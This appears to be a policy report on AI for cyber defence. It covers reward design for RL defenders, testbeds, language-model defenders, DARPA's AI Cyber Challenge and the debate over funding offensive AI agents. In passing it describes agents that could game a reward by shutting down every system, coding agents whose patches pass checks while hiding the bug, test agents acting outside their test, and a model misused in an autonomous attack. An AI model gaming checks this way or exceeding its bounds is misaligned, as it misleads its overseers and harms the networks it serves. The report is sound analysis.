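A real defender has to act on alerts that are often wrong. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 machines, of which 10 are compromised. Its detector flags 95% of the compromised machines and 1% of the healthy ones. Isolating a machine causes 10 units of harm in lost work, and leaving a compromised machine connected causes 200.

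On average, the detector will flag 9.5 compromised machines and 99.9 of the 9,990 healthy ones. The probability that a flagged machine is compromised is therefore 9.5 divided by 109.4, or about 8.7%. Leaving it connected has an expected loss of 8.7% of 200, or about 17 units, compared with 10 for isolating it. Isolation has the lower expected loss whenever the probability exceeds 10 divided by 200, or 5%, so the agent isolates every flagged machine, although about nine in ten are healthy.

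With these costs, the agent is right to isolate the flagged machines. Isolating them costs about 1,094 units, and the detector misses an average of 0.5 compromised machines, which adds 100. The total is about 1,194 units, compared with 2,000 for doing nothing.

It may be better for the agent to check every flagged machine a second time before isolating it. Suppose the second check is independent, as accurate as the first, and costs 1 unit per machine. If the agent isolates only the machines that fail both checks, about 90% of the isolated machines will be compromised, and the total cost falls to about 405 units. This works only if the attacker does little harm during the second check. Reinforcement learning suits such problems because it scores whole sequences of actions, including the cost of delay.

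Suppose the organisation is a hospital. Five hundred of its machines run clinical systems, such as patient monitoring or drug records, and are as likely as the others to be compromised or flagged. Disconnecting one does 500 units of actual harm, and leaving a compromised one connected does 2,000. Disconnecting a clinical machine is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that it is compromised exceeds 25%. At 8.7%, the agent should leave it connected and call a person.

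But if the designers gave every machine the same penalty of 10, the agent will isolate five or six clinical machines, nearly all of them healthy. Its score will fall by about 55 units. The hospital will lose about 2,700, compared with an expected 950 if the agent had left those machines alone. More training would not help, because the agent is already doing what it is rewarded for.

Leaving out the penalty for isolating machines would be worse, because the agent would then get its best score by disconnecting all 10,000. Lohn and colleagues similarly warn that an agent told only to keep malware off every system could succeed by turning every system off. Someone who knows the hospital has to set these penalties, and testers have to measure interrupted care separately from the agent's score.

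### Moving towards real networks

Researchers can make a practice network more realistic by emulating it. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a simulated network, in which code represents the machines and what happens to them, from an emulated one made of virtual machines. A virtual machine runs a real operating system and real programs, so an attack on it has to work as it would against a physical computer.

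Training a defensive agent takes thousands of episodes and perhaps millions, according to Oesch and colleagues. An automated attack on a realistic eight-machine laboratory takes one to two hours, so 100,000 episodes there would take between 11 and 23 years. Lohn and colleagues found that each simulated step in CybORG takes only about three milliseconds. Agents therefore have to train mostly in simulation, and emulation is more useful for checking the simulator and testing the finished agent.

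DARPA's programme Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments (CASTLE) combines simulation and emulation. DARPA announced it in October 2022 as a way to build realistic networks and train agents against skilled, persistent intruders (DARPA, 2022). The work has three parts, according to MeriTalk's *DARPA Seeks to Harness AI for Automated Cyber Assessments*: creating the networks automatically, learning to defend them while they stay in operation, and listing the paths an attacker could take. The programme was planned to last four years. Separate contractors build the simulation, the emulation and the agents, and Oesch and colleagues report that the agents' developers must also show that the agents work on part of a real network.

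DARPA's *Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments* also promises public datasets generated with the toolkit, which other researchers could use as benchmarks after the programme ends. These would provide some of the shared data requested in the roadmap, although data from an artificial network cannot replace records of how real organisations run their networks.

Vanderbilt University leads one of the CASTLE projects with a four-year, $6.89 million grant, according to *DARPA CASTLE*, a page by one of its researchers. The University of Virginia's *RAMPART* describes a $2.15 million subcontract that runs until August 2027. Funding on that scale supports a few research groups, and for less time than the five to ten years that CSET recommended.

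The Vanderbilt team built an emulated testbed and used it to repeat the second CAGE challenge. According to *Research Team Status*, a progress report on the SoS-VO website for security researchers, the work showed differences between the CybORG simulator and the emulated network. The team's agents combine a readable decision structure with learned components, and include a way to recognise situations unlike those in training. The researchers report that the agents resist attackers who change tactics. Other teams would need to repeat that test before a hospital could rely on the result. Even so, an agent that recognises unfamiliar conditions could at least hand control to a person.

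Oak Ridge built its own environment, Cyberwheel, after trying to extend CybORG. The developers had found that CybORG's network layout was hard to change, that its attacker was inadequate, and that it had no emulated version. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (2024) presents Cyberwheel as both a simulator and an emulator, in which researchers can change the network, the rewards and what the agent sees. The first results came from an agent that learned to place decoys, but only in simulation.

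A British defence programme built four increasingly realistic environments, the last of which included virtual machines and physical hardware, and tried to move an agent from a simulator to a real system. Hicks and colleagues cite a report of some success after a large engineering effort. Such a transfer is therefore possible, but each new network may need skilled work that a small utility could not afford.

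### Lessons from the 2025 workshop

Twenty-five specialists from universities, companies and governments met online in November 2025 to discuss what makes a good training environment. Hicks and colleagues, who include researchers from the NSA and Microsoft, published the conclusions. They think the main bottleneck is how researchers turn a network defence problem into a learning task, and that better learning algorithms would help less. These are expert judgements rather than experimental results, but they come from people who have built such environments.

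Some researchers divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts, virtualisation and modelling. Virtualisation is the difference between the practice network and the real one, including its machines, users and attackers. Modelling is how they translate the network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A perfect copy of a hospital's network would close the first part, but an agent trained in it could still fail on the real network if it had received information that no real sensor provides, or if every action had taken the same time.

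Workshop participants called such information "magic" observations. For example, a simulator may tell the agent whether a machine is compromised, which real defenders have to infer. The remedy is to build observations from the alerts of real security tools, as Cyberwheel does. Simulators also need to model time realistically. Many have the attacker and defender take turns, but real attackers do not wait, and restoring a server may take much longer than blocking a connection.

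The specialists recommend starting with a small problem that preserves the essential decisions, then adding realism in stages and checking each stage against real software. They advise against relying only on attackers with fixed strategies, and recommend training attacking and defending agents against each other where possible. Simulated users should produce enough ordinary traffic and harmless but unusual activity to make detection difficult.

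This partly answers the roadmap's question about attacking agents. A defender can learn from simple scripted opponents but will probably be fragile. Better attacking agents could do serious harm if stolen, so the facility that trains them has to guard them.

Hicks and colleagues prefer a few reward signals tied closely to the real goal over a long list of bonuses and penalties, which an agent can exploit. They suggest starting with small networks and moving to larger ones, because sparse rewards are harder to learn from. They also warn against judging an agent by its average reward, which measures only how well it optimised the score it was given. In addition, they recommend recording which machines the attacker reached and what the agent did to each, and repeating the training several times from different random starting points.

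### Language models as defenders

A language model has already learned about computers and attacks from text, so a developer can deploy it on a new network without training it there first. Earlier researchers tested language-model defenders with open-source security tools. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested two such defenders as administrators of Microsoft Defender XDR, a leading commercial product for protecting individual machines.

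The laboratory had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine. In each round, the model read records of the previous attack and proposed which protective rules to switch on. Ordinary software then checked the proposal and rejected rules that did not exist, changes that would help the attacker and changes that exceeded a budget. The budget for each round was 0.66, and switching on a blocking rule without a trial period used 0.33, so a model could make two such changes. NodeZero, an automated attacking product, then tried to break in again. Both researchers work for its maker, Horizon3.ai, which has a commercial interest in this kind of testing.

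The two models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, and Foundation-Sec-8B, a much smaller security model from Cisco. Each went through four trials. In six of the eight trials, the model settled on the same three rules, usually within three rounds, though in one of those six Claude ended with two of the rules set to record attacks without blocking them. The Cisco model ended one trial with no protective rule switched on.

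The rules that the models chose produced only 1.8% of the recorded blocks in the Claude trials and 0.7% in the Cisco trials. The rest came from Microsoft's own automated response, which acts alongside the rules and whose decisions customers cannot inspect. One rule, meant to stop the theft of passwords from memory, fired 55 times, mostly in response to ordinary Windows activity, while NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal credentials.

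These percentages probably understate the rules' effect, because Microsoft records a rule's action against a given process at most once an hour but does not limit how often it records the automated response. An evaluator who counted only the total blocks would have credited the language models with blocks that Microsoft's software made.

Microsoft's software also behaved differently from day to day. Automated blocks rose from 111 to 991 between two attacks on the same laboratory, two days apart, with no rules switched on. Alerts left over from earlier runs may explain part of the rise, because Prinos and Brush had not yet begun a full clean-up between runs. In some early trials the automated response shut NodeZero out so thoroughly that the researchers got almost no data, though a customer would want that result.

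Prinos and Brush present their results as a test of the method, not a ranking of models. They used one laboratory, one attacker and one product. They did not compare the models with a human administrator or a standard set of recommended rules, so the trials cannot show whether a language model adds anything. The laboratory also had no people working in it. The budget stood in for disruption, and nobody could observe whether a rule would have stopped a nurse from opening a record. The models chose settings between attacks (hardening) and did not respond to an intrusion in progress.

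### What a shared testbed must supply

The first requirement is a set of linked networks. Agents that learn by trial and error need a fast simulator, and every agent needs to be tested on an emulated network running real software. The simulator and the emulated network should share an interface so that researchers can run the same action in both and compare the results. A final test on a section of a real network, as in CASTLE, would expose problems that both had missed. Some of the networks should resemble those of hospitals and water utilities, including their old equipment.

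The testbed also needs commercial security products, since a defending agent will have to work alongside them. Licences are expensive for a university, but the vendor's cooperation may matter more than the price. Prinos and Brush could not reset one part of Microsoft's automated response through software, so someone had to do it by hand after each experiment. A public facility could negotiate better controls, notice of product updates and fuller records, which a single research team would struggle to get.

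The testbed's simulated attackers and users need as much work as its simulated machines. Public ranges that score attacking agents, discussed in a later section, can supply some of the attackers, but they do not measure whether a defender kept a hospital running. The testbed should keep some networks and attackers secret so that developers cannot train their agents for the test. It should also restrict access to its most capable attacking agents. Operators of real networks would have to supply data on normal traffic and false alarms, perhaps under the controlled access that CSET proposed.

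Scores should cover both security and service. An evaluator could report how many machines the attacker reached, how long essential services were down, how many healthy machines the agent isolated and how often it asked for help. Hospital staff should help decide how heavily the score penalises an interruption. The attacker's records can show blocks that are missing from the defender's records. Evaluators should also run each test repeatedly and compare the agent with a simple rule, a human team and the commercial product on its own.

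A grant for the testbed has to fund permanent staff as well as computers, or the testbed's networks and software will be out of date within a few years.

### The 2023 agenda after language models

Language models have removed some of the obstacles that Lohn and colleagues described. They accept text of varying length, so a new machine or tool does not require a new neural network design. They can keep notes on an intrusion, and they can make useful suggestions without first completing 100,000 practice episodes. The case for spending public money on ever larger training simulators is therefore weaker than it was in 2023.

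Reinforcement learning still has some advantages over language models. The winning CAGE agent was tiny and chose an action in about a thousandth of a second, which would suit a device that cannot run a large model or wait for a remote one. Hicks and colleagues add that such an agent learns from the network itself and does not rely on human assumptions, which attackers often exploit. The two methods can also be combined. For example, language models could play varied attackers and users while a small defender trains against them.

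The other recommendations of 2023 have aged better, and progress on them has been uneven:

| Request in 2023 | What has followed | If the defender is a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, more realistic simulators | Cyberwheel, the British environments, repairs to CybORG | Less need for training, more for testing |
| Shared testing ranges | Emulated testbed at Vanderbilt under CASTLE | Needs commercial products and live users too |
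| Shared data | DARPA planned public datasets | Still needed to build realistic tests |
| Competitions | A fourth CAGE challenge | Should include both kinds of agent |
| Research on attacking agents | Workshop advice to use varied, learning opponents | Capable attackers are easier to obtain and need guarding |
| Thresholds for letting agents act | The March 2026 strategy sets none | Still needed |

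Someone must also decide how serious an interruption is when a language model defends the network. In the Microsoft tests, the designers did this through a budget for new rules, and they had to choose its numbers just as they would have had to choose rewards. If the budget gave a drug-records server the same weight as an office printer, a language model could cause the same disruption as the badly trained agent in the hospital example.

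These studies have not yet shown that language models defend networks better than agents trained in simulation, because none of them ran both on the same network against the same attackers. Researchers could make that comparison on a shared testbed at modest cost, and should do so before abandoning either method. Until then, testing facilities, which both kinds of agent need, are a safer use of public money than a large training programme for either.

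## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: prizes for finding and patching flaws automatically

Agents can also find and repair flaws in a program's code. Researchers can test this more easily than the defence of a live network, because they can give the agent an exact copy of the program and check whether a given input still crashes it after the repair.

Between 2023 and 2025, DARPA supported work on finding and patching software flaws automatically, mainly with prizes awarded through its AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, the seven competing systems together found 86% and patched 68% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs.

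### Who paid and how teams qualified

DARPA (2023) announced the competition with two ways to enter. Up to seven small businesses would get funding in advance, and other teams could enter without it. In March 2024, a panel of government experts chose seven companies based on their written proposals, and DARPA (2024) gave each of them $1 million.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), the health department's equivalent of DARPA, joined the same month. It committed $20 million for prizes and for bringing the resulting tools into use. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* cites a 300% rise over a decade in ransomware attacks on health care, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Some of these attacks forced hospitals to send patients elsewhere.

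Hospitals use much of the same open-source software as other organizations, so a health agency had good reason to pay for general tools. But the final tested medical software less than one might expect. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, list no planted flaws in the final's three programs for medical images and health records, so a system could score on those programs only by finding real flaws. Many of these researchers belong to the winning team, and others helped run the competition.

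Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their language models, or $50,000 per finalist, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft gave cloud credits for the semifinal. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a project of the non-profit Linux Foundation, advised the organisers on realistic tasks and advised the teams on what open-source projects need. Engineers at Google (2024) helped design the tasks and built a trial system to test them.

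About 40 systems competed in the semifinal in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Each received modified copies of the same five programs, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. The top seven teams won $2 million each and had a year to improve their systems. To receive the money, they had to agree to release those systems as open-source software after the final (DARPA, 2024).

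The scored round of the final began on 26 June 2025 and ran for 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams could not interact with their systems after launching them, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper by members of the winning team. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, which brought the total prize money to $29.5 million.

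### Finding a flaw

A system first builds the program from its source code, along with small test drivers that each feed an input to one part of the program. The organisers took most of this arrangement from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source projects. This step can fail. For example, the network analysis program Wireshark came with 47 test drivers of about 21 gigabytes each, which probably filled the disks of some systems.

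The search relies on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. Suppose an image viewer sets aside 64 bytes for a picture's title, then copies as many bytes as the file specifies. The fuzzer starts with a valid picture and changes bytes at random. If a change makes the program run code it had not run before, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further. Eventually it changes the title's length to 200, and the program writes past the end of the 64 bytes set aside.

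Such an overrun doesn't always cause a visible failure, so the system builds the program with a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory misuse and immediately stops the program. The input that triggered the stop proves the flaw exists, because anyone can run the program on it and get the same crash.

Random changes rarely produce a valid compressed file or PDF, so a fuzzer may never reach the code that runs only after the input passes a format check. A language model can read the code, work out what input it accepts and write a short script that generates valid input, which the fuzzer then varies. In some systems the fuzzer also reports which code it cannot reach, and the model tries to write an input that reaches it.

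To estimate how much the models added, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the planted flaws. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in programs written in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven competing systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Together they found 22 such flaws, 15 of them in tasks where the system received a recent change to the code and had to check what the change had broken. Such a system could also help a project check each change before accepting it.

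### Repairing it

To repair a flaw, the language model receives the crash report, searches the source code for the cause and drafts a patch. The system rebuilds the program, then reruns the crashing input and the program's own tests. If anything fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. Some systems also try other inputs that exploit the same flaw, or fuzz the patched program for a few minutes.

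In the image viewer, a good patch would compare the title's length with 64 before copying. A bad patch might stop the crash by rejecting every picture that has a title, and the program's tests would catch the error only if one of them opened such a picture.

Automatic checks can miss many wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, the crashing inputs for the planted flaws. Experts read the 53 patches that passed every automatic check and found that 20 (38%) were wrong. Agents sometimes limited the number of times a loop could run, for example, without correcting the error that made it endless. The two highest-scoring competition systems did better, but 16% and 21% of their patches were wrong.

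The organisers therefore checked patches by hand after the round. They also banned fixes that only hide a problem. For instance, if a program releases the same piece of memory twice, a patch could stop the crash by removing every instruction that releases memory, but the program would then use more and more memory. An open-source project that adopts such a system will also need someone to review the system's patches, and many projects have too few people to handle the reports they already get.

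### The scoring rule

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the score for each task as:

Score = A × (D + P + R + B)

D is for discovery, which earns 2τ points for each proof of a distinct flaw, where τ falls steadily from 1 at the start of the task to 0.5 at the deadline. P is for patches, which earn 6τ each. R is for judging whether another tool's bug report is correct, which earns 1τ.

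B stands for bundles, in which a system links its findings about the same flaw. Correctly linking a proof and a patch earns a bonus of half their combined value, and linking them to a bug report adds three points. A system loses as many points for a wrong link as it would have earned for a correct one.

The accuracy multiplier, A, is 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the system's submissions that are accurate. A system might prove a flaw halfway through the task, when τ is 0.75, and patch it with a quarter of the time left, when τ is 0.625. It would earn 1.5 points for the proof, 3.75 for the patch and about 2.63 for linking them, a total of about 7.88. If half its submissions on the task are wrong, A is 0.94 and the score falls only to 7.38. If four in five are wrong, A is 0.59 and the score is 4.65.

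Giving patches a high value was sensible, because a proof without a patch leaves the maintainer with more work. But the penalty for errors looks too light. A team that submitted one bad patch for every good one would lose only 6% of its score, while a volunteer who received those patches would probably stop reading them. Even so, the penalty moved Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, from second place to third, behind the security company Trail of Bits, because only 32% of its patches were correct. Theori won $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

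### Results of the semifinal and the final

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | About 40 | 7 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Real flaws found, by DARPA's count | 1 | 18 |

Most of the improvement was in finding flaws. The improvement is not a clean measure of technical progress, because the tasks, budgets and rules changed along with the systems and language models. In the semifinal, for example, a system could score for a patch only if it had itself proved that the flaw existed, which held back systems that were better at patching flaws than at finding them.

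The percentages also pool the work of all the teams, so an organisation that installed a single system should expect lower figures. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won easily with 393 points, while Trail of Bits scored 219. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, proved the existence of 43 flaws and patched 31 correctly, though these totals may include real flaws as well as planted ones.

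Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their systems largely stopped scoring partway through the round. The last-placed system, Lacrosse, never recovered after its central scheduler ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only ordinary techniques would have finished in the top three. This finding is useful to anyone who wants to deploy such systems, but it makes the ranking weak evidence about which methods work best.

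DARPA reports an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as one successful proof, patch, report assessment or bundle, and puts total spending at $359,000. Dividing total spending by the cost per task gives about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' data, which exclude duplicates, imply only about 430.

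DARPA may have counted duplicates, since Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. With duplicates excluded, each success cost about $830 on average. If all the spending is assigned to the correct patches, each patch cost about $3,600. Even that may be less than a specialist would charge, but that figure excludes the two years of work building the systems.

The real flaws are better evidence of practical value than the planted ones. DARPA reported that the systems found 18 real flaws and patched 11. CyberScoop noted that all 11 were in Java programs and that the systems patched none of the six flaws in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. By either count, the systems patched a smaller share of the real flaws they found than of the planted ones.

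These numbers are small, but there are reasons to expect a difference. Experts wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training, and a few were labelled backdoors that a system only had to delete. The competition also counted a flaw only if a test driver could make the program crash, which excluded flaws such as weak passwords and missing access rules that let an intruder in without crashing anything.

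### After the competition

All seven teams released their code, but hardly anyone else could run it because the systems depended on the competition's cloud infrastructure, which no longer existed. In March 2026, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim et al., 2026) described all seven as largely unusable outside their original teams. By August, Chin and colleagues had narrowed this claim to a majority of the systems.

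Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a framework that lets people run the systems on their own computers and combine parts of them. After adapting Atlantis to the framework, they used it to find ten new flaws, three of high severity, in eight open-source projects. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) announced that OpenSSF took over as the framework's host in April 2026. OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) describes other flaws the finalists' systems found in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing program.

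DARPA and ARPA-H set aside a further $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their technology into software for critical infrastructure, including hospital systems. ARPA-H also funded Zhang and colleagues' analysis. There is still little public evidence that hospitals or utilities routinely use the systems.

Meanwhile, language models have improved so much that many defenders now use them without a competition system. In June 2026 OpenAI said that users of its tool Codex Security had marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed since March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*. This figure comes from the company and is not comparable with 43 patches that experts had checked. Trail of Bits now works with OpenAI's models too. In the first week of a joint project, its engineers found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects, according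 to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*.

A British government trial suggests that the design of the competition systems has remained useful longer than their code. Staff spent £13,000 on model fees to search the public code of nine departments with frontier models, and made 407 findings, some already known. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that the models worked best as parts of a structured process, each with a narrow task. The competition systems used models in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make such systems simpler, but still see a need for conventional tools to check the models' work.

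Testing a 2026 model on the 63 planted flaws would not easily settle the comparison. DARPA has been publishing the competition's materials, so the model's training data may include the answers, and a fair test would need new flaws.

### Prizes, grants and contracts

DARPA had run a similar competition, the Cyber Grand Challenge, whose final took place in August 2016. Machines competed to find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. DARPA (2016) named Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, the winner. The programs they worked on were simplified and ran on an operating system made for the event, so Mayhem's success showed only that the idea could work. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper from the later competition, presents the use of real software and compulsory open-source release as the main advances over 2016.

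A grant pays researchers to investigate something, whatever they find, and a contract pays a chosen supplier for specified work. With a prize, the government does not have to choose the best team or method beforehand. Neither Team Atlanta nor Theori was among the seven companies funded in advance. One of the smallest finalist teams came fourth after having language models write over 90% of its code, a plan that a panel judging proposals in 2023 might well have rejected.

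The AI Cyber Challenge was only partly a prize for results. Of the $29.5 million, $7 million went to companies for written proposals, and $14 million went to the semifinal winners, who could use it to pay for another year's work. Only $8.5 million, or 29%, depended on the final. Four of the seven companies with advance funding became finalists, compared with three of the roughly 35 other entrants. Either the panel chose well or the money helped, and both explanations support providing some funding in advance. Without it, small teams must risk their own savings or find an employer who will pay them to compete.

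The White House memorandum of July 2026 asks for prizes that attract at least three private dollars for each federal one. The AI companies' credits for the final came to about $1.05 million, a small fraction of the prize money. To reach three to one, the 42 entrants would have had to contribute an average of about $2 million each in unpaid work and other support. Some may have done so, but most probably did not. An agency that applied the ratio strictly could therefore rule out a competition like this one.

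Prizes are also a poor way to learn why a system worked. The organisers collected data mainly to monitor and score the systems, so Zhang and colleagues often could not tell a weak method from a software failure. They recommend keeping fuller records and having the organisers build a standard system to compete alongside the teams. Research grants are better suited to the repeated, controlled experiments needed to distinguish weak methods from software failures. Contracts are better when an agency needs specific software examined. In September 2026, for example, DARPA selected Xint.io to research flaws in messaging applications used by the military, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026).

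The competition's most avoidable failure was in maintenance. DARPA required the teams to publish their code, but it did not make the main prizes depend on whether anyone else could run it. A future sponsor could hold back part of each award until an outside project had used the system for several months, then sign a separate contract for upkeep. Holding back a quarter of Team Atlanta's final prize would have given the team a $1 million incentive to make Atlantis work on other people's computers.

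## Public funding of research on frontier models as attackers

The systems in DARPA's competition only had to crash a program and repair it. An intruder has to turn the crash into control of the machine, move on to other machines and find something worth stealing. Frontier models can now do parts of this work, and researchers disagree about whether to build agents that can do all of it. The evidence favours public funding to measure how well existing models can attack. Support for training stronger attackers is weaker, because a thief can copy a trained agent quickly, while hospitals can take more than a year to install patches.

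### The argument for teaching agents to hack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for building attacking agents. Its argument has three premises.

The first is that attackers will build such agents whatever defenders do. A tailored break-in used to take skilled people weeks or months, so criminals either concentrated on a few rich targets or sent the same crude attack to thousands. Suppose a specialist charges $10,000 to attack a small company, succeeds half the time and steals $5,000. The expected loss is $7,500, so the attack isn't worth attempting. If an agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, the expected profit is $40 per company, or $400,000 across 10,000 companies. Zhuo and colleagues have in mind a criminal who is skilled, wants money and mainly lacks staff.

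The second premise is that safeguards on AI models do not constrain people who run their own copies. Developers filter training data, train models to refuse harmful requests, adjust their internal workings, screen inputs and outputs, and restrict access. An attacker who has downloaded a model can remove the screening and undo the refusals with a little further training. Filtering training data also has limited use, because many attacks come from reasoning about a system rather than recalling a published exploit.

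The third premise is that defenders need their own attacking agents to find the weaknesses an attacker would use. Companies already hire specialists to do this through penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break into their systems. Zhuo and colleagues want agents to do it at the scale at which criminals will soon work.

They derive three proposals from these premises. Researchers should build tests that cover every stage of an attack. They should move from agents that follow a developer's script to agents that learn by practising in cyber ranges, where an exploit visibly succeeds or fails. They should also confine the resulting agents to audited ranges and use what the agents discover to build purely defensive tools.

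The paper describes offensive AI as "essential defensive infrastructure" but does not recommend public funding for it. Someone could accept all three premises and still want companies to pay for the work.

### How well the premises hold

Evidence for the first premise already exists. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers had its model Claude direct ordinary penetration-testing tools against several networks at once, with little human involvement. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point treat this as the first documented autonomous cyberattack. Costs are also falling. In *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, Song (2025) reported that frontier models could find previously unknown flaws for "a few dollars".

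The attackers of September 2025 used a company's model and free tools rather than training their own agent. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) rated how far AI had advanced in each stage of an attack, from no known effect to large-scale use. They found that most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research settings, while attacks that deceive people, such as phishing and faked voices, were already widespread. That review is a year old and predates the strongest current models. Zhuo and colleagues reply to such doubts that phishing kits were also unreliable at first and spread because they were cheap. This is a persuasive argument that AI-driven attacks will spread, but a funding agency cannot use it to estimate how soon.

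The second premise is correct for models that attackers run themselves, but safeguards can still cause useful delay. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), published in September by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put foreign and freely downloadable models only months behind the American frontier. During those months, a criminal who wants the best model has to use one that its maker can monitor. Dotterrer and colleagues cite British government tests in which the expert effort needed to get around safeguards against biological misuse rose fortyfold in six months, though the testers still got past the safeguards on every model. Cyber safeguards may do better or worse, but a few months' delay would allow time to repair some important software.

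The third premise matters most for funding and is the least settled. DARPA's competition showed that a system can find and repair flaws without being able to break into anything. A full attacking agent adds information about which flaws to repair first. A federal agency with 400 known flaws and staff to repair 40 a month needs to know which flaws lead to its databases. An agent that had rehearsed the GeoServer intruders' route to the database server would have shown the victim why repairing its map servers was urgent.

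But choosing targets has been one of agents' weakest skills. Dotterrer and colleagues report that minor configuration errors could distract even the best agents from a nearby flaw that would have given them control of a machine. The agents could often exploit a flaw once someone pointed it out. If agents still choose targets poorly, they would be least reliable at the job defenders most need them to do. This finding comes from studies published before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so researchers need to test it on current models before anyone relies on it.

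### Objections to building attackers with public money

One objection to funding this research is that the attack agents, or the methods for making them, will spread. In response, Zhuo and colleagues propose assigning each version a release tier based on its measured ability, running the agents in isolated ranges with complete logs, and training separate defensive agents on what the attackers find. Only the defensive agents would leave the range.

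This reply is in tension with their second premise, that access controls on commercial models fail because restricted models leak or other people reproduce them. A university's attacking agent could leak in the same way. Withers notes that Anthropic does not consider its systems secure against a determined effort by an advanced state, and few universities are better protected. Test agents can also act outside the test, as Anthropic's did when they submitted visa applications.

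It is also hard to make an agent purely defensive. Guo and colleagues list defensive skills that also serve attackers. Software that finds flaws in one's own program can find them in someone else's, and software that installs patches automatically can install malware. Even a patch helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack everyone who has not installed the patch. Releasing the patch and a test for it would be safer than releasing the agent that wrote them, but users would still have to install the patch quickly.

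Another objection is that finding flaws faster doesn't help if patching remains slow. Song cites an average of 471 days for hospitals to deploy patches. At that rate, if an agent found new flaws in hospital software, many hospitals would remain exposed for well over a year after vendors published the patches.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American technology companies that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian ones that did not. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws.

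The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure also fell by about two thirds, but only because the companies disclosed more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. The more useful result is that this number did not rise. It reflects how quickly some of the world's richest software companies repaired their products. It does not show that hospitals installed the repairs or that volunteer maintainers could keep up.

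The third objection is that public money may speed up attacks more than defence. Zhuo and colleagues do not address this directly, but argue that attackers will advance anyway. Guo and colleagues expect frontier AI to help attackers more in the short term, since an attacker can tolerate errors and needs only one success. Defenders also have to test each repair before installing it. The balance could later shift as defenders use AI to remove flaws and build safer software. The two papers share an author, Wenbo Guo, so they are not independent. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) cites the Berkeley-led research for the more hopeful point that AI could let defenders work with greater speed, scale and consistency.

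A grant of a few million dollars will not advance frontier capabilities when AI companies spend billions. It could make a larger difference to a criminal group with no research staff if it paid for an attack agent that the group could download and run for free. A funding agency should therefore ask what a project would let people do that they could not do already. Measuring how well a commercial model attacks a test network adds little to anyone's ability, whereas training and publishing a new attack agent could add a lot.

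Withers proposes a programme built around this distinction, in which the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, would fund work that helps defenders more than attackers. His examples include models that are harder to deceive, ways for organisations to analyse threat data jointly without revealing it to one another, and automated proofs that software lacks certain kinds of flaw. He does not propose funding amounts. The programme still needs some research on attacking agents, because the agencies can only tell which work favours defence if somebody measures what attackers can do.

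### Questions worth funding

Researchers should measure how a model's attacking ability grows with computing power and with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Withers writes that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. METR substantially improved the model's performance by changing the harness, and still saw room for improvement when the time ran out. A single published score can therefore be far below what a patient attacker would achieve, so researchers should test each model with several harnesses and budgets and report the cost of each success.

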